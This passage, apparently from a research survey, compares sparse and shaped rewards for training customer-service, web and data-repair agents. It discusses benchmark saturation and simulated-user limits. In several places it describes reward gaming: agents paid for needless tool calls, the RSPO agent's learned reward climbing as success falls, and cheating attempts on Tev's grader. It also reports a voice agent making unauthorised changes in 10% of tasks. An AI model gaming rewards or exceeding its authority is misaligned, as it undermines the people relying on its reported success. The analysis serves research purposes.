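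*How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (Mishra, Saeidi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of clearer evidence of consistency. Its method leaves GPT-4o's weights unchanged and adds the customer's earlier requests, the relevant policy rules and a short list of suitable tools to each message. Over five attempts per task on τ-bench, average success rose only from 51.4% with ordinary tool calling to 52.8%, but the reported improvement in pass^5 was 12.7%. A better prompt also belongs among the baselines, since it costs far less than training.

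### Practice with simulated users, tests with people

Every simulated user in this report's cases is a language model instructed to play the part. An agent can learn to do well with a simulated user without getting better at dealing with people. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters.

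Copies of a small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, were trained with GRPO, each with a different simulated user. The starting model, the reward and the two model judges that scored each whole conversation stayed the same. One simulated user was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model prompted to act as a user. Another was the same model after fine-tuning on the users' side of WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots.

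Then 283 people each wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two anonymous assistants shown side by side, choosing the better reply at each of at least five turns.

| Comparison | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-playing user, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |
| Trained with user fitted to real messages, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
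| Fitted user, against role-playing user | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |

After training with the role-playing simulated user, the assistant's score in tests with that same user rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but tests with people showed no detectable difference. A team that tested only with the simulated user would have reported the 20-point improvement and missed the result with people.

Testing with a different simulator doesn't necessarily expose the problem. Suh and colleagues also tried two role-playing users that were more realistic, one that opened with a real person's first message and one that had assigned traits such as impatience. The assistant trained with the basic role-player still gained 20 and 17 points with these users, but only 12 with the user fitted to real messages. The airline agent and the agents in *SpeechGym* and UserRL were all tested with a new simulator, which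 is better than keeping the old one, but the new one was also a model playing a role.

Using a stronger 14-billion-parameter model or a 32-billion-parameter model as the role-player also did not significantly improve the trained assistant on WildBench, a test built from real requests. Enlarging the fitted user did improve it. Assistants trained with fitted users of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters beat the untrained model in 68%, 68% and 75% of comparisons, respectively.

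These results come from open-ended chat, so they may not apply fully to customer service. The fitted user's advantage on WildBench was largest for creative writing and not significant for mathematics or coding, where answers are right or wrong regardless of the conversation. A flight cancellation also has a right answer, but the agent must first get the details from the customer. Suh and colleagues leave tests on τ-bench for later work. CollabLLM is a partial counterexample, because it was trained with GPT-4o-mini playing the user and still pleased the 201 people in its study. Its assistant was larger, and its reward included task success measured against a reference, which may have kept it from learning only to please the simulated user.

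### The state of τ²-bench

Four of the comparisons above depend on τ-bench, τ²-bench or the spoken version of its tasks, and these benchmarks are becoming too easy. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model that newer ones have since overtaken, solved 82% to 94% of τ²-bench tasks, depending on the domain and the simulated customer. An agent that solved 94% of the 50 airline tasks would leave only about three unsolved, too few to compare it with another good agent.

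The trained agents in these cases scored well below the saturation level, so saturation doesn't invalidate the comparisons between rewards. Faulty tasks are a bigger concern. Earlier work had found dozens of invalid tasks in τ-bench, which a corrected release, τ-bench Verified, repairs. Mishra and colleagues had people read conversations with GPT-4o playing both agent and customer, and found that the simulated customers sometimes drifted from their instructions, usually late in a long exchange. Their input method's lead in pass^5 grew once they removed the tasks with bad instructions or wrong answer keys, so faulty tasks can hide real differences between agents.

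Another problem is overlap between training and test tasks. The airline agent had probably practised on earlier versions of its test tasks. The benchmark comparison in *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) lists 115 retail and 50 airline tasks for both τ-bench and τ²-bench, which is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. Modecrua and colleagues' evidence for transfer to retail is also unclear, because they write that the agent had no retail training but label retail as trained in their table. The retail experiment avoids the overlap problem because its test tasks were kept out of training.

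### Harder tests

Keren and colleagues built a harder successor, τ^c-bench, with the same three domains and nearly the same number of tasks. They chose the tool calls for each task first and then wrote a story to fit them, the reverse of the usual order. A simple statistical model generated thousands of plausible sequences of tool calls, a clustering step picked varied ones, and a language model wrote a customer and a database to fit each. An agent with partial hints had to solve each task before the team made it harder, for example by making the customer vague or adding a tempting flight that turns out to be full.

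Gemini 3 Flash fell to between 28% and 61% on these tasks. The new tasks more than double the variety of tool combinations, so part of the drop suggests that the old benchmark tested a narrow range of skills. Another part comes from simulated customers designed to be uncooperative, and it is unclear how closely they resemble real ones.

*ToolTurns* tests whether an agent can keep resolving requests as a conversation continues. Each of its 2,620 conversations starts with a vague request, such as when the big game is, followed by two more that depend on what the agent said. The best of nine agents resolved 69.6% of the requests but completed all three in 39.8% of conversations. Every agent did worse on the follow-ups than on the opening request. A model judges success, so the scores are less certain than those from a database check.

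*ShopSimulator* (Wang, 2026) presents a harder shopping test, on which even the best models fully succeeded in fewer than 40% of tasks. They particularly struggled with long searches and with using what they knew about the shopper.

Harder tasks aren't always better for comparing rewards, because a 4-billion-parameter agent that fails nearly every task gives no more information than one that passes nearly every task. Zhou and colleagues couldn't tell at all which of their rewards worked better when they used models that rarely completed a retail request.

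### Measuring reliability beyond pass^k

Pass^k repeats one task with one customer brief, while real customers vary and often want several things. *ToolTurns* partly addresses this by reporting the share of whole conversations completed. If the three requests in a conversation were equally hard and independent, an agent that resolves 69.6% of requests would complete 33.7% of conversations, so the average again explains most of the reported 39.8%. Gholami and colleagues also scored the conversations for qualities such as relevance and efficiency. The ranking by quality could differ greatly from the ranking by success, so quality scores can't replace a measure of completion.

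Chuang and colleagues instead vary the simulated customer, who can be expert, ambiguous or confused. A judge attributes each failure to either the agent or the simulated customer, because the harder personas also made more mistakes of their own. Without this step, the agent would be blamed when a customer asked for the wrong thing. The four-part scheme of Rabanser and colleagues, described in the first section, also scores robustness and predictability.

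These success rates do not distinguish harmless failures from harmful ones. An agent fails the task whether it gives up and transfers the caller to a person or cancels the wrong ticket. Fan and colleagues also counted unauthorised changes, which their trained voice agent still made in 10% of tasks. An airline deciding whether to deploy the agent would need that figure as much as the 53% success rate.

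## When shaped rewards beat sparse ones, and when they did not

Shaping seemed to help some agents and hurt others. This could be because the cases differ in how often the model succeeded before reinforcement learning, what the added reward measures, which turns get credit, and whether the added reward changes which behaviour earns the most reward.

| Case | Success before reinforcement learning | What the added reward measures | Where the credit falls | Does it change the best behaviour? | Result against a sparse reward |
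|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice agent | 24% on the test, apparently much less in training | Whether a tool call runs | Each turn, with later rewards | Yes, needless calls pay | Not measured |
| Airline agent (large) | 58% | Match with an answer key, plus any lookup | Each turn | Yes | 14 points lower, then 1.5 higher after recalibration |
| Retail agent | 37% | Share of required database changes | All turns equally | Only if the agent sometimes fails | 5 points higher after one update |
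| Shopping assistant | 60%, after fine-tuning | Quality of correct answers | Whole answer | Yes, among correct answers | Not measured |
| CollabLLM | 9% on code, 11% on mathematics | Simulated result, length, interactivity | Each reply | Yes | Not measured |
| UserRL (4B) | Average score 0.29 | Partial progress, with less weight if late | All turns equally | Yes, speed pays | Not measured |
| TruthRL | 49% | Declining instead of guessing wrongly | Whole answer | Yes, on purpose | 4 points fewer right answers, 20 fewer wrong |
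| ChatGPT update | Not published | User ratings | Not published | Yes | Not published |

Of the three cases with a sparse-reward result, TruthRL's is the easiest to explain, because a sparse reward never favours declining to answer, however long the training. The airline and retail teams wanted what the sparse reward measures, a completed task, and added other rewards only to achieve it faster or more reliably. In those two cases, a sparse reward is a serious alternative to a shaped one.

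### Rewarding tool calls in the voice and airline agents

The voice agent earned 0.1 for each successful call, and its success rate more than doubled. The airline agent, which earned 0.3 for any lookup along with other per-turn rewards, ended up performing worse than it had at the start.

The most likely reason is that the airline agent could already learn from the outcome. Without call rewards, 84% of the voice agent's groups carried no signal. For the airline agent, Modecrua and colleagues counted dead turns, which contribute nothing to the update because the rollouts in the group don't differ there. They found that 27.5% of turns were dead under the sparse reward and 11% under the first per-turn scale. This fits the agent's starting success rate of 58%. If every task were equally hard, an agent with that rate would get the same result on all four attempts in only 14% of groups. The per-turn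 rewards could therefore add little signal, and they could still distort the existing signal.

Both teams measured how much signal was missing. The missing signal plausibly explains their final results, but neither team tested its reward on an agent that started at the same level as the other team's agent.

A successful tool call may also be more informative in a phone conversation. The voice agent's tool calls often failed because it had misheard a name or number, so a successful one was some evidence that it had heard correctly. The airline agent read its customers' messages as text, and its lookups were equally common in successful and failed conversations. Testing this explanation would require making the same comparison on voice rollouts.

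It's also unclear how much harm the airline agent's per-turn rewards did. The sparse run and the per-turn run each succeeded in roughly 56% of practice conversations. The 14-point gap between them appeared only on the test, which used a different simulated customer, different task versions and different decoding. If the per-turn rewards had made the agent much worse, its success in practice should have suffered too. The results for the two agents therefore don't really conflict, because one agent has no sparse version to compare with and the other's sparse run differed in more than the reward.

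### Sparse rewards in airline and retail training

A sparse reward raised the large airline agent's success rate by 10 points, but one update with a sparse reward seemed to make the retail agent worse. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) help reconcile these results in *MUA-RL*, where they trained customer service agents from the same Qwen3 family on a reward of 0 or 1. One of their agents has 14 billion parameters, like the retail agent.

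| | Airline agent | Retail agent | MUA-RL agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-30B-A3B, fine-tuned first | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned first |
| Updates | 60 | 1 | about 125 |
| Practice conversations | about 1,900 | 48 | about 32,000 |
| Complete success before sparse training | 58% | 36.7% | 53.7% (retail) |
| Complete success after | 68% | about 35% | 66.0% (retail) |

(The larger conversation counts assume that both teams count a batch in tasks.)

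Much of the conflict comes from how success is measured. The retail agent's drop showed mainly in the share of correct database fields, which Zhou and colleagues use as their main score. The table reports complete success, which fell by about six conversations in 400, a difference that could easily be chance.

Training length probably explains most of the rest. A single update from 48 conversations is a small, noisy step, whereas MUA-RL's 14B agent gained 12 points on retail tasks over a full run with the same kind of reward. A 32B version trained without prior fine-tuning also improved on retail, from 50.2% to 61.6%, so such a gain doesn't require fine-tuning first. This explanation is well supported but untested, because nobody has followed one retail agent from its first update to the end of training under both rewards.

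Sparse rewards did not reliably help the airline agents either. The large model's other sparse run ended below its starting point, and the small model barely improved.

In the retail team's test of its immediate effect, partial credit beat the sparse reward with the 14B model and again with Qwen3-8B, where its field score was higher in all three seeds, by 0.048 on average. The advantage may fade with more training. When Ma and colleagues trained app-using agents to completion, the final scores under graded and sparse rewards were within about 2 points of each other. Perhaps partial credit mostly speeds up early learning.

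### The case for a plain outcome reward

Zhao and colleagues, from the Chinese delivery company Meituan and two research institutions, rejected intermediate rewards deliberately. Earlier projects had rewarded agents for correct formatting, for choosing the expected tool, or for the share of calls that ran successfully. Zhao and colleagues give three reasons for leaving all of this out:

- Many different conversations can end in the right database, and a reward for particular calls penalises the other valid routes.
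- An agent can collect rewards for format or syntax without finishing the task.
- A complicated reward may discourage the agent from trying things out.

They first fine-tuned the models on about 2,000 synthetic conversations. Then they trained them with GRPO on the 165 tasks of the original τ-bench, with eight rollouts per task and GPT-4o playing the customer. The table gives success rates for the 32B model on three parts of τ²-bench and on BFCL's multi-turn tasks.

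| Training | Retail | Airline | Telecom | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2% | 23.5% | 24.8% | 19.6% |
| Fine-tuning only | 58.2% | 31.1% | 19.3% | 26.0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 61.6% | 41.0% | 28.1% | 19.3% |
| Both | 67.3% | 45.4% | 28.3% | 28.4% |

Overlap with the training tasks probably raised the retail and airline scores, as in the airline project. Telecom and BFCL are cleaner tests because the agent was not trained on either with reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning lowered the telecom score, but reinforcement learning with the sparse reward then raised it above its original level. On BFCL, reinforcement learning helped only after fine-tuning.

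Two further results support the argument. As training went on, fewer tasks had all eight rollouts fail, so the shortage of signal shrank without any shaping. The agents also got better at partial work that earned them nothing. On telecom, the 14B agent met 32.9% of the completion criteria after fine-tuning and 54.3% after reinforcement learning. (The untrained model met 46.6%, so part of this was recovery.)

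The other strong example is an agent that operates websites and doesn't converse with users. In *WebAgent-R1*, Wei, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained two small models to carry out requests on forums, maps, shops and similar sites by reading the page's code. The reward is 1 if the final state satisfies the environment's own rules, such as having reached the right page, and 0 otherwise. The models first imitated 9,460 demonstrations, then practised on 647 tasks and were tested on 165 others.

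| Model | Untrained | After imitation | After sparse-reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.1% | 20.0% | 33.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.5% | 20.6% | 44.8% |

The Llama agent slightly outscored an earlier method, WebRL (42.4%), which requires training a separate model to judge outcomes. Wei and colleagues chose the simple reward mainly to avoid that extra model. They mention intermediate rewards as a possible extension and don't argue that these would do harm.

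They also tried reinforcement learning without the imitation stage. The 3B model started at a 6.1% success rate and got slightly worse. It often wrote incomplete commands, such as ones with missing arguments, and rarely earned a reward. Imitation solved this problem without shaping, even though shaping should help most when rewards are this rare. For an agent that nearly always fails, the serious alternative to shaping is therefore fine-tuning followed by a sparse reward, which adds no new reward for the agent to game.

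Good demonstrations aren't always available, and more imitation isn't always better. Demonstrations with long written reasoning raised the 3B model's starting score to 24.5%, but it finished at only 30.3%. The team suspects that the model had become too set in its reasoning to explore. The difference between 30.3% and 33.9% is about six tasks, so it could also be noise.

Neither project can show that a sparse reward is better than a shaped one, because neither trained a shaped version. Zhao and colleagues compared only the two stages of their own training, and they too list finer reward shaping as future work.

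They also shaped τ-bench's reward by dropping the requirement, present in some tasks, that the agent tell the customer particular facts. This requirement got in the way of learning to use the tools. In the water bottle task described in the first section, an agent that makes the right return but never tells the customer the two savings figures would now earn the full reward.

### When the turn reward rises and success falls

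Zhao and colleagues were right to worry about gaming. In *RSPO*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on WebShop, a simulated shopping site where it has to find and buy a product that matches a written request. They scored each step with a separate 3-billion-parameter model, which they had trained on collected rollouts so that its step scores added up to the final result.

When Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained with GRPO on these scores alone, its success rate rose at first and then fell, while the average learned reward kept climbing. The team didn't isolate the cause, but a likely one is that the agent moved towards behaviour that was unlike the scorer's training data and so was scored less accurately.

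Their remedy uses the learned reward only to find new behaviour, and leaves the outcome to decide what the final agent learns:

1. Copy the agent and train the copy for three updates on the learned turn reward.
2. Let the copy produce a batch of rollouts, and replace their learned rewards with the actual outcomes.
3. Train the original agent for three updates on outcomes alone. An eighth of each batch comes from the copy's highest-scoring rollouts and the rest from the agent's own.
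4. Discard the copy and start again from the updated agent.

A mistaken turn reward can still slow the copy down, but it can't make a failed rollout count as a success in the final agent's training.

| Model and test | GRPO on outcomes | With the copy's rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, WebShop | 65.1% | 70.6% |
| 1.5B, household tasks | 69.0% | 74.7% |
| 7B, WebShop | 68.5% | 75.0% |
| 7B, household tasks | 78.4% | 80.2% |

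These are averages over three seeds, with standard deviations of up to 7 points, so any single gain is uncertain. But the team also tried the method with two other algorithms, and it raised the average in all twelve comparisons.

Based on the published settings, the method generates about 2.3 times as many rollouts as the baseline for each update of the final agent. Liu and colleagues ran a control that partly accounts for this extra practice. When they trained the copy on outcomes instead of the turn reward and kept everything else the same, the 1.5B agent reached 64.1% on WebShop, no better than plain GRPO. The turn reward therefore seems to have contributed something that extra practice alone did not.

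How long the copy trains on the turn reward also matters. In a separate set of runs on WebShop, plain GRPO scored 61.7%. Three updates on the turn reward per cycle gave 66.4%, but five or ten gave 61.7% again. The team takes the drop as a sign of reward gaming. The published rates are all multiples of 1/128, which suggests a test of 128 episodes. If so, the lost gain was only six episodes.

The remedy also requires the copy to succeed sometimes. If all its rollouts fail, replacing their rewards with outcome rewards sets every reward back to 0.

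### Tev's reward for verified progress

Tev, the project from Adobe Research and UCLA mentioned in the first section, trains agents for tasks on which every attempt may fail. In one, the agent has to rebuild a retailer's data warehouse from six months of damaged files. It works alone at a command line and doesn't converse with a user. For each rollout it earns

$$R = S + 0.25\,\Phi(s_T)$$

where $S$ is 1 if the agent submits work that passes a strict check and 0 otherwise, and $\Phi(s_T)$ is a progress score from 0 to 1 for the files as the agent left them.

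Hu and colleagues can calculate this score exactly because of how they build the tasks. A program first generates a complete, correct warehouse, then writes it out as ordinary files and damages them in known ways. The agent gets only the damaged files. The grader keeps the original, so it knows what every stage of the repair should look like. The score is a weighted sum over stages:

$$\Phi(s) = \sum_v w_v\,\tilde{c}_v(s)$$

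The weights $w_v$ add up to 1. The credit $\tilde{c}_v$ for a stage is the lowest score among that stage and all the stages it depends on, so a correct sales total calculated from a wrong table earns nothing. The score also falls if the agent damages work it had already finished.

Since $\Phi$ is 1 whenever the work passes, any success earns 1.25. A failure earns at most 0.25, even if the agent repairs everything but does not submit. Partial progress therefore can't earn as much as success, whereas the voice agent could earn as much from ten extra calls as from solving the task.

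This ordering is weaker than the guarantee for potential-based shaping. Hu and colleagues gave up that guarantee so that failed rollouts could earn different totals. They checked for such differences in 24 groups of eight rollouts on the warehouse task. All 192 rollouts failed, but the progress scores differed within every group.

Their drawback appears when agents succeed only some of the time. An agent that passes half its attempts and achieves nothing in the others earns 0.5 × 1.25 = 0.625 on average. An agent that passes only 40%, but completes 95% of the task when it fails, earns 0.4 × 1.25 + 0.6 × 0.25 × 0.95 ≈ 0.64, so training would favour the agent that succeeds less often. The team shows that this can happen only when the difference in success rate is less than $0.2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the lower rate, so the difference can never exceed 20 percentage points.

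The distortion can be larger with the shopping assistant's gated reward. An assistant that gives perfect advice 70% of the time and fails otherwise earns an average reward of about 1.05, slightly more than one whose advice is always correct but plain.

When every rollout in a group fails, the factor of 0.25 cancels out under GRPO, and progress becomes the entire objective. Hu and colleagues consider this safe only because their score measures exact progress towards the correct result. Before accepting a task, they tried 14 ways of cheating on it, such as submitting empty files or copying the input, and required each to score 0.

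### Tev against a sparse reward

The team compared rewards on Qwen3.5-9B, using the same 264 training tasks and 18 separate test tasks for every reward, with five attempts at each test task. The mean score in the table includes partial credit.

| Training reward | Mean score | Tasks solved at least once | GPU-hours per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.25 | 1 of 18 | |
| Sparse | 0.25 | 1 of 18 | 16.7 |
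| Success, plus the progress score itself at every turn | 0.29 | 1 of 18 | 9.7 |
| Success, plus changes in progress, turns compared with whole rollouts | 0.28 | 1 of 18 | 10.9 |
| Success, plus changes in progress, turns compared by position | 0.29 | 2 of 18 | 9.0 |

The clearest benefit of shaped rewards is that they reduce computing time. The team discarded groups in which every reward was equal and kept sampling until it had eight useful ones. With a sparse reward, this nearly doubled the computing time for each update. The sparse version also failed to improve, even though each of its updates used as many useful groups as the others. One possible reason is that those groups came only from tasks the model could already solve sometimes, but the team didn't test this.

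The evidence for better results is weaker. The mean score rose by 0.04, but this measure somewhat favours the shaped versions because it gives credit for partial progress, which they were trained on. The best version leads by only one task when counting complete solutions.

The three shaped versions hardly differ in mean score, so which turns received the reward mattered less here than whether the reward measured progress at all. When the agent received the full progress score at every turn, it was rewarded repeatedly for staying in a good state, and more of its rollouts reached the length limit before it submitted anything.

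The larger Tev agent, with 27 billion parameters, solved 5 of the 18 tasks at least once in five attempts, up from 3 before training. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also solved 5, but it succeeded in 28% of individual attempts, compared with 16% for Tev. The team reports no final score for a version of the larger Tev agent trained with sparse rewards.

### What a conversation lacks

Everything that matters in a Tev task is in files that a program can read after each turn, but much of the progress in a customer service conversation is information, which leaves no trace in the database. Zhou and colleagues surveyed widely used agent benchmarks and found that most check only the final state, including those for software repair, websites and desktop computers. ToolSandbox does check milestones along the way, but they cover only part of the chain.

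A developer can fill some of this gap for simulated customers. The hidden written brief fixes what the customer wants, so a program could check the tool log for the right lookups. Checking that the agent explained a fee correctly, or that the customer really agreed to it, usually takes a model judge, which an agent can learn to exploit. Real customers have no such brief. They may also change their minds halfway through, which changes the correct final state, whereas Tev's correct answer is set before the agent starts and stays fixed.

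The order of events also matters more in a conversation. Tev's reward for a whole rollout depends only on the final files, so two agents that reach the same result through different steps earn the same total. That is sensible for repairing a warehouse, but not for an airline agent that should ask before it cancels a booking. A progress score for conversations would have to include the steps the agent took, which are the hardest part to check with a program.

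The telecom tasks in τ²-bench are the closest to Tev's conditions because a program can inspect the simulated customer's phone. Even on these tasks, the partial scores were too coarse for Zhou and colleagues to distinguish between their rewards.
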